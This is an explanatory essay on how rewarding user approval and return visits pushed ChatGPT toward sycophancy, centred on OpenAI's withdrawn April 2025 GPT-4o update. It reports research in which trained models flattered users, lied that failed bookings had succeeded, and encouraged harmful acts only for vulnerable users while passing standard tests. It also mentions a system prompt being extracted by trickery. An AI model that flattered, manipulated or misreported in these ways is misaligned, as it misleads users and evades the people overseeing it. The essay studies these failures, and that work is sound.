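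chance that people choose A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

If people choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time, for example, the reward model has to score A about 1 point higher. After training on many such choices, it can score answers that nobody has rated. A pattern across millions of clicks can therefore affect every conversation, though a single click has almost no effect.

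OpenAI tests each candidate version's safety and its skill at tasks such as math and coding. Specialists also talk with it in what the company calls "vibe checks". If the results look good, OpenAI runs an A/B test with a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their "usage patterns".

### Training and release decisions

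When user reactions serve as a reward, training adjusts the model based on individual answers. In a release decision, reactions only help OpenAI choose among existing versions, but the decision can take account of behavior that is hard to trace to any one answer, such as whether someone returns the following week. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) caution in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than quick reactions.

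OpenAI's post describes using thumbs ratings in both training and A/B tests, but mentions usage patterns only for A/B tests. It doesn't specify which patterns, although the share of users who returned each day or week was an important measure for the product team by then. On the public evidence, OpenAI has used users' approval as a reward in training, and return visits have probably influenced which versions it released.

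That influence could add up over several updates, and OpenAI released five major ones to GPT-4o in about a year. If each version it chose to release brought people back partly by being slightly more agreeable, the model would drift toward flattery even if OpenAI never used return visits as a reward in training.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's AI assistant would receive a heart, or "Love", reaction. They used it in training and also recommend it as one check before a release. Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions when real users tried those versions.

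### Local user preference optimization

ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers to the same question and asks which is better. According to passages ziyunli quotes from a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner and colleagues, ChatGPT showed such comparisons millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the results. Internally, OpenAI called this approach "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

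Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on these signals showed little improvement on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning. Yet GPT-4o brought the reported "wow" rise in daily active users. The two results suggest that OpenAI had made the model more appealing without making it much more capable. They don't prove that the appeal came from flattery. Someone who wants help with a difficult email may be right to prefer a clearer or kinder answer, and a science test wouldn't measure that improvement.

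GPT-4o's success with users led engineers to keep relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. If daily users were part of that success, engagement also influenced training indirectly, because OpenAI kept using a method that had brought people back, without needing to reward individual answers for doing so.

It is less clear when thumbs ratings became part of training. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had collected them for years but apparently not used them as a reward before April 2025. But OpenAI's first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how the company teaches its models. Both accounts could be right if the ratings had previously played a smaller or different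 role.

### How weights change the winning answer

Whether a reward for user approval produces flattery depends on how heavily it is weighted. Suppose someone asks whether a weak business plan is ready for investors. An honest answer points out the flaws, and a flattering one praises the plan. The scores below are invented, and each total is the main reward plus the approval score times its weight.

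| Answer | Main reward | User approval | Total at weight 0.2 | Total at weight 0.6 | Total at weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.22 |

The honest answer leads by 0.3 on the main reward and trails by 0.5 on approval, so the other answer scores higher overall once the weight on approval exceeds 0.6 (0.3 ÷ 0.5). Changing the weight doesn't change users' opinions of either answer.

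If the honest answer led by only 0.05 on the main reward, a weight of 0.1 on approval would reverse the order. Approval is therefore most likely to change which answer ranks higher when the main reward scores good and bad answers almost equally, as may happen with personal advice. OpenAI gives a similar explanation of the April 2025 update. It believes new signals, including thumbs ratings, weakened a primary reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

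Training can turn a small lead in reward into a large change in behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which typically seeks a higher reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. If there are only two possible answers and training works perfectly, their result becomes:

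odds of flattery after training = odds before training × e^(β × flattering answer's lead in total reward)

Here β measures how strongly training pushes the model toward high rewards. Suppose the model flatters 30% of the time before training and β is 10. At an approval weight of 0.8, the flattering answer's reward is 0.1 higher than the alternative's, and its share rises to 54%. At a weight of 0.2, its reward is 0.2 lower, and its share falls to about 5%. If the model almost never flattered before training, the same 0.1 advantage would make little difference.

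### Whether people's choices reward agreement

The business plan example assumes that people give flattery higher ratings. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in an influential early paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They studied 15,000 pairs of answers from which crowdworkers had chosen the one they preferred for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and calculated which features predicted the crowdworkers' choices.

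Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of whether an answer would win. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chances.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each endorsing answer from 4,096 attempts. When they used the preference model to select answers or train a model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

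Newer evidence makes the general preference for agreement look weaker. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separate agreement that a user's claim deserves from agreement that it does not. In three collections of human choices, they measured how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one:

| Who chose | Margin in favor of agreement | Margin when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
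|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now LM Arena | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries, for the Community Alignment dataset | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

People showed no strong overall preference for agreement, and it was often most popular where the user was right. But Chatbot Arena's visitors are the closest of the three groups to ChatGPT's users, because they choose between answers in ordinary use. They favored agreement far more when someone was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. Their margin in favor of agreement also rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones. Training on their choices could therefore make a model agree in some of the conversations where agreement does the most harm.

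Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because someone who holds a mistaken belief may mark down an answer that corrects it. They did not test this conjecture. By their reasoning, ratings from ChatGPT's users might be especially biased because users rate answers to their own questions, whereas a company can ask paid raters to judge answers to other people's questions.

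Researchers tested how often reward models favor agreement. For each question in which a user expressed a false belief, a model generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. OpenAI's private reward models may do better or worse.

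### Training on users' reactions

Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta is a close public counterpart to OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings, because it involved real users. Users could leave a heart on a reply from Meta's assistant, and about one reply in a thousand received one. The researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, with the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. They compared the versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each.

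| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on experts' choices, not from the users in the test. Replies became more cheerful as the weight increased, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

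The version with the highest weight also began to say goodbye unprompted, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Training for approval can therefore encourage an assistant to end conversations rather than prolong them.

Approval was still linked to return visits. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For thumbs-up ratings, the figure was 5%. People who already like an assistant may both praise it and return to it, so these links don't show that earning more hearts brings people back. But Han and colleagues chose hearts as a reward partly because of these links, and they suggest exploring retention itself as a future training signal.

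Simulations have shown how badly this kind of training can go when some users reward harmful answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users, whom other language models played. It learned different behavior in each of four settings:

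- In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent.
- When a booking tool failed, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the dangers.
- On political questions, it agreed with users' views, however extreme.

In those experiments, every simulated user could reward bad behavior. In a later version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users would do so. The model learned to recognize these users from details about them and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. An A/B test that reported only average ratings would probably miss the problem too, because the 2% would be pleased and the rest would have no reason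 to complain.

Safeguards were only partly effective. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped. In the booking setting, however, this filtering led the trained model to stop lying about bookings and discourage them instead, which is harder to detect.

These results show what a model can learn from bad incentives, but they don't measure how often real users create those incentives. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful behavior, and in the main experiments users' ratings were the only reward. OpenAI combines user approval with several other signals.

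### Rewarding later outcomes

One remedy is to ask people for a rating after they know the outcome. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate them in *RLHS*. In one task, a simulated customer talks to a shopping assistant and chooses a television. A language model then reveals whether the television has the resolution the customer needed, before an evaluator rates the assistant. A false claim about the resolution therefore no longer earns a good rating.

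In a study of 200 people, the researchers compared this method with training on immediate ratings. Each person used an assistant trained with one of the two methods.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
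| Value of the choice, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The assistants received almost identical immediate satisfaction ratings, so a company choosing between them on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Simulating later outcomes suits choices with a clear result, such as whether a television meets a requirement. Simulating whether someone was right to leave a job or a partner would be much harder. Rewarding return visits instead would not solve the problem, because flattery can increase those too.

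Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. In the business plan example, with an approval weight of 0.8, that penalty would be 0.1, which exactly cancels the flattering answer's lead. The model would then flatter 30% of the time, as it did before training. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them. The researchers did not test their version, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

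Replacing human ratings with an AI judge can create the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to write grading instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony favored answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model under each set of instructions. These models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained under instructions that emphasized the opposite values. The difference is modest, and the researchers chose the values because they were likely to produce it, but it shows that well-meant instructions can encourage sycophancy without any clicks from users.

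### OpenAI's current practice

OpenAI has not said it will stop training on users' reactions. The changes it announced in May 2025 mainly concern release decisions. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over problems with a model's behavior, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to specialists' hands-on testing.

The most detailed evidence about training since then dates from December 2025, when Altman called for better use of user signals in his code red memo and OpenAI said it had limited their influence. OpenAI has not published the weight it gives to users' approval, so outsiders cannot tell how strict that limit is. In the business plan example, cutting the weight from 0.8 to 0.7 would limit approval's influence, but the flattering answer would still score higher. OpenAI also has not said whether it still uses LUPO,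 or which usage patterns count when it compares versions.

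## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' reactions influenced both how OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o and its decision to release it. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company explained the failure in two posts, and employees later described the launch decision to reporters, so the public record of this release is unusually detailed.

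### From rollout to rollback

Most of these dates come from the second post, in which OpenAI reconstructed the week:

- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI started to roll out the update.
- Friday, April 25: It finished the rollout. Altman wrote on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality".
- Saturday and Sunday: Users filled social media with examples of absurd praise. On Sunday Altman admitted that recent updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the hidden instructions it adds to each conversation.
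- Monday, April 28: OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.
- Tuesday, April 29: Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and would soon reach paying ones, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI published its first explanation that night.
- Friday, May 2: It published the second, longer one.

In one joke prompt that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, a user proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Other answers were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes ChatGPT's reply to someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls: "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Users chose which answers to share, and some were trying to provoke the model,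 so these examples show how bad the answers could be but not how common such answers were.

The system prompt may have made the flattery worse. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the model into revealing the prompt before and after the change. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the first version instructed the model to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking", while the second instructed it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model at OpenAI, as saying that the launch prompt had "unintended behavior effects". But changing the prompt was not enough, since OpenAI started replacing the model itself the next day.

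### The decision to launch HH

OpenAI's engineers created many candidates for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some users. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its answers and, according to the four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back to it daily.

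All the finalists had already done well on intelligence and safety, so the choice between them in the A/B test may have depended largely on personality. Nobody has published the size of HH's lead, and even a small one could have been decisive. If 60% of users returned each day and OpenAI tried each version on 100,000 people, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 0.4 percentage points only one time in twenty. A lead of half a point, or 500 people, would therefore look like a real improvement.

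Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH. A member of the team said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI still released HH.

OpenAI confirms the main point of this account. Testers had subjective doubts about the update, but its test results were good, and OpenAI launched it "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It now says this was "the wrong call".

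OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had no measurements to support those doubts. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance and the way models mirror users, but their work was not yet part of release reviews. The risk was already known. OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy, and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022.

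OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about changes in tone and style, while the employees describe a discussion of sycophancy before the launch. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion took place outside the formal tests. OpenAI says users in the trial liked the model but doesn't mention HH's effect on return visits, so the evidence that HH brought people back more often comes from the four employees.

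Users could like HH on average in the trial even though many complained after the launch, because an average can be favorable when some users strongly dislike a change. Suppose that, among 10,000 people, HH brings back 300 who would otherwise have stayed away that day and drives away 100 who would have returned. The return rate rises by two percentage points, even though 100 people have a reason to complain.

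Flattery is also easier to recognize by comparing responses. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' discussions about ChatGPT, found that some people detected sycophancy by giving the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, or by pretending to be a second person. Someone in an A/B test usually sees only one version and may take its praise at face value, but after the launch, people could see that ChatGPT was praising everyone.

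### OpenAI's diagnosis and the return to GG

In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second post said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, improvements to memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

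Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined HH had a simpler explanation: they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, similarly said on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback.

Changes that look harmless separately could together make a model sycophantic. As an invented example, suppose training originally favors an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.3 points, and each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.12. After any one change, the honest answer still leads by 0.18, but after all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06. The effects of the real changes may not have simply added together. OpenAI says, for instance, that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but says it has no evidence of a general effect.

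Such an interaction would explain why OpenAI didn't find the problem when it tested the changes one at a time. But the company also tested the combined model, and some of its specialists noticed that something was wrong, so the interaction wouldn't explain why OpenAI launched the update.

OpenAI went back to GG, a version it had released in late March, even though GG was one of "the last couple of" updates Altman had criticized on Sunday. OpenAI chose GG to keep its gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company also adjusted the system prompt of the model that remained in use, but that prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does.

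OpenAI says it introduced the new thumbs reward in the update after GG, so that reward cannot easily explain why GG was sycophantic. LUPO, the older practice of training on users' choices between two answers, is a more likely cause, though no public test has isolated its effect on GG.

### A technical error or a predictable result

The episode can look like an engineering mistake. OpenAI combined changes that had each seemed useful, had no test for the sycophancy they caused, and misjudged a warning from its own staff. It withdrew the update within days, even though trial users had preferred it.

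The update can also look like the product of a process that worked as designed. If a company rewards approval in training, tests which candidate model brings the most people back, and lets the test results override its specialists, it should expect to release a flattering model eventually.

Several facts favor the first reading. Sycophancy broke OpenAI's published rules, and the company later trained GPT-5 specifically to flatter less. OpenAI also says it expected the update to be "fairly subtle", which does not suggest a plan to win users with a dramatic change of personality. The quick rollback is weaker evidence of good intentions than it appears, because people were publicly ridiculing ChatGPT and keeping HH would have damaged OpenAI's reputation.

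The second reading explains the choice of HH better. HH did well on return rates, which were already an important measure for the product team. GG was also sycophantic, which suggests that the problem wasn't limited to one faulty combination of changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also write that a series of updates earlier in 2025 increased use of ChatGPT while making it act more like a friend. But they say OpenAI restored GG because of its technical abilities, not its popularity.

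Choosing models by engagement doesn't always favor the most ingratiating one. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a series of chat models whose developers compared each new version with the previous one in A/B tests of engagement. Version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model trained on user traffic, well above the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions, but engagement fell when real users tried it. The A/B test thus exposed a model that had learned to score well without pleasing people. HH passed OpenAI's A/B test, so its users did like what it had learned, at least on average and in the short run.

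Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, complicate both readings. They measured sycophancy in three openly documented models after each stage of training, using three tests:

- whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects
- whether it adopts the user's opinions
- whether it protects the user's self-image when giving advice

After training on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

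GPT-4o may therefore have tended to agree with people before OpenAI trained it on their reactions. If so, a badly weighted reward or a preference for models with high return rates could have strengthened the tendency but didn't create it. The finding doesn't explain why HH was so much worse than earlier versions. The three models are small, and their developers may have relied on preference data less heavily than OpenAI relied on users' reactions.

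Neither reading explains why OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, which its own rules prohibited. Haste may have contributed. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report, published two weeks before the update, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. More time might have produced a formal test, but specialists had already raised doubts before OpenAI decided to launch.

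It is also unclear how much the thumbs reward, the other changes and the system prompt each contributed, or whether GG won its own A/B test because people returned to it more often. Outside researchers can't run experiments to find out. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the latest fixed version of GPT-4o that OpenAI has provided through its API dates from November 2024, before both GG and HH.

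The two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports parts of both. A training error could have made HH more flattering than anyone intended, but OpenAI still chose HH over the other finalists, despite its specialists' doubts, because of users' reactions. A better-balanced reward would have made this failure less likely, but popularity could still have outweighed a warning about behavior when OpenAI decided what to release.

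### The promised changes

OpenAI made promises in both posts. The table compares the main ones with what it has since published or done.

| Promise | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before a release | OpenAI published results for GPT-5 in August 2025, but not for GPT-5.1 that November |
| Let behavior problems block a release even if A/B tests look good | No known case involving flattery |
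| Give specialists' hands-on tests more weight | Visible only inside the company |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test with users "in some cases" | Too loosely worded to check |
| Improve A/B tests and other evaluations | Early A/B tests of GPT-5 measured how common sycophantic answers were |
| Test models against the Model Spec | OpenAI released a set of such tests in March 2026 |
| Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations | The GPT-5.1 safety report disclosed that some results had worsened |
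| Give long-term satisfaction more weight in feedback | OpenAI has not explained how it measures this |
| Let users choose between personalities | Available by October 2025 |

OpenAI also said it would train models away from sycophancy, strengthen safeguards for honesty and explore "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behavior. In July 2025, Georgetown Law concluded that outsiders could not tell whether the company had carried out its fixes, because it had published only general summaries and had not arranged independent checks.

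The best evidence that OpenAI acted came a week later, with the release of GPT-5. The company had scored the model's answers for sycophancy on conversations that resembled real use, and had used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

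These results come from OpenAI itself, and a model trained to do well on a sycophancy score can be expected to do well on similar tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had warned Goldman in April that a company trying to teach a model not to be sycophantic may instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". The A/B figures are some reassurance because they come from real conversations, but they too depend on OpenAI's ability to recognize subtle flattery.

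The promise to block releases is harder to assess. In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the warmer model that its leaders later credited with helping growth recover. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives no sycophancy score. It reports that both versions did slightly worse than their immediate predecessors on difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, and that Instant, the faster version, also did slightly worse on mental health. In early measurements of real use, Thinking improved on emotional reliance, while Instant may have worsened. Instant still did better than the version OpenAI had released in August.

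GPT-5.1's launch shows that a worse result on a behavior test doesn't automatically stop a release at OpenAI. The company never promised to block a release over every small decline, so the launch did not clearly break a promise. OpenAI hasn't said how large a decline would stop a release.

OpenAI's later safety reports emphasize risks other than sycophancy. The safety chapter of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has sections on prohibited content, images and mental health, but none on sycophancy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced these tests as part of its response to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and to Astra's hacking abilities, not to prevent flattery.

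## Whether users prefer and return to flattering assistants

OpenAI chose HH because trial users liked it and, according to four employees, came back to it more often. But HH differed from earlier versions in several ways, so the trial could not show that flattery brought people back. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of flattery, though most measure only whether people approve of a chatbot or say they would use it again.

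### Approval

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) is the most direct test. The researchers first compared 11 AI models with human advisers. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the poster 51% of the time.

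The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. In the third and most realistic, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two chatbots. One chatbot validated their actions about as readily as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved of them. The table shows how the two groups differed after the live chat, on seven-point scales.

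| Outcome | Effect of the validating chatbot |
|---|---|
| Quality of its replies | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 |
| Belief of having been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |

People preferred the chatbot that had made them more sure of themselves and less willing to make amends. This would support the commercial concern about flattery if the validation was undeserved. In the live chats, nobody could check who had been at fault. The imagined dilemmas provide clearer evidence because Reddit readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, and validation made participants even more confident that they were right.

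The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the differences in the table reflect both a liking for validation and a dislike of criticism. When the researchers tried a neutral chatbot, people often took its answers as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison using political topics. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, participants consistently preferred chatbots that validated their beliefs to ones that challenged them. Brief chats with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme, made people more certain of them, and raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. Participants considered the chatbots that validated them unbiased and those that challenged them highly biased.

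The researchers also found that validation made the chats enjoyable, whereas one-sided facts changed people's attitudes. An assistant that presents both sides of an issue might therefore keep much of its appeal.

Ratings from ordinary use also suggest that people can approve of answers that serve them badly. *Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowering" ones, which could give people false beliefs or in which people handed over moral judgments or important personal decisions. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word. Even the most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

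The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, interactions with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs up than average.

Ratings fell well below average when a conversation showed that people had already acted on Claude's suggestions in ways that conflicted with their values, often because they regretted it. But ratings stayed above average when a conversation showed that people had adopted a false belief, which suggests that they hadn't noticed it was false.

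These ratings don't prove that users liked the risky parts of the conversations. Only some users left ratings, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer.

The researchers also tested whether a preference model would reward disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite them and generated 32 answers to each. A preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best one for each prompt. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers. A company can therefore avoid much of the bias in raw ratings, but a general instruction to be honest and harmless may not be enough to discourage these answers.

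People like flattery less when it is obvious. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read other people's conversations with chatbots and rate the chatbots' behavior. The ratings separated sycophancy into three parts: uncritical agreement, excitement, and obsequiousness, which includes excessive flattery and eagerness to please. Readers liked excitement, disliked obsequiousness, and had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. They also saw the more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic, so training a model to flatter less may also remove some of the warmth that people value.

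Readers may notice flattery of a stranger more easily than flattery of themselves. But some ChatGPT users objected to being flattered, according to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. They said ChatGPT's feedback became meaningless once it would validate any position, and some lost confidence in their work after realizing that ChatGPT's praise had been empty. Others welcomed the validation and said it had helped their mental health.

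### Intended reuse

In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people who received validation rated their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher than those who received criticism. They gave these ratings right after a single conversation, and the ratings did not commit them to using the chatbot again.

Asking people to choose between chatbots is a better test. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabeled chatbots and pick the one they would most want to continue talking to. One chatbot was sycophantic, one challenged the user and one was neutral. The neutral chatbot, a middle option that Cheng and colleagues lacked, used a second AI step to remove validating language from its replies.

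People chose the sycophantic chatbot over two others 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. This is good evidence that validation attracts people even when they have alternatives other than criticism, though each conversation lasted only three turns.

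The main contrary evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In this study, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with a stranger. Before most of these decisions, participants discussed the choice for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. The baseline chatbot imitated the usual manner of products like ChatGPT. The other was also instructed to help people feel confident in the choice they were already leaning toward.

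After each chat, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. They knew the researchers would carry out one of these choices for 1% of participants, so they had a small reason to answer truthfully.

| | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Usefulness rating | – | 0.07 points lower |
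| Enjoyment rating | – | 0.03 points lower |
| Chosen again | – | 1.5 percentage points less often |

The last difference is small enough that it may be due to chance. But participants had about 10,000 of these conversations, so a strong preference for extra flattery would have shown up.

The choice of model mattered more. Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to choose to stay with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-4o, and found it more useful and enjoyable. They did not know which model they were using, and at least for these decisions they preferred GPT-5.2, even though GPT-4o's most devoted users had complained that it was colder.

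Conlon and Schwardmann's results are compatible with Ibrahim and colleagues' if people like flattery only up to a point. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with two that did not flatter, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering chatbot with one that flattered even more. The topic probably mattered too, since people may want comfort about a quarrel but facts about an investment.

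An experiment on warmth found the same kind of limit. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal calculations to create five versions, from cold and formal to intensely friendly. The friendly versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, which is different from agreeing with everything the user says. People found the moderately friendly version most appealing and rated the friendliest one lower.

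A limit of this kind would give less reason to fear that competition makes assistants ever more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model favored the user's leaning on average, but the tendency had not grown since 2024. The researchers suggest that companies may already provide about as much validation as people want.

People could still want more flattery than is good for them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, however, the baseline chatbot did little harm. Compared with having no chat, it brought the views of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and it improved accuracy on questions with a correct answer. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected it to push people's views further apart. The more sycophantic version moved people's views neither closer together nor further apart.

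Advice about money can therefore be useful even with the level of flattery that users like, although Cheng and colleagues found that validation made people less willing to apologize. Conlon and Schwardmann compared flattering advice with no advice, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with criticism. Flattering advice could be better than none and still worse than a more honest answer.

### Actual return

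None of these experiments measured whether people chose to come back. Two longer trials come closer, although participants in both were told when to use the chatbot.

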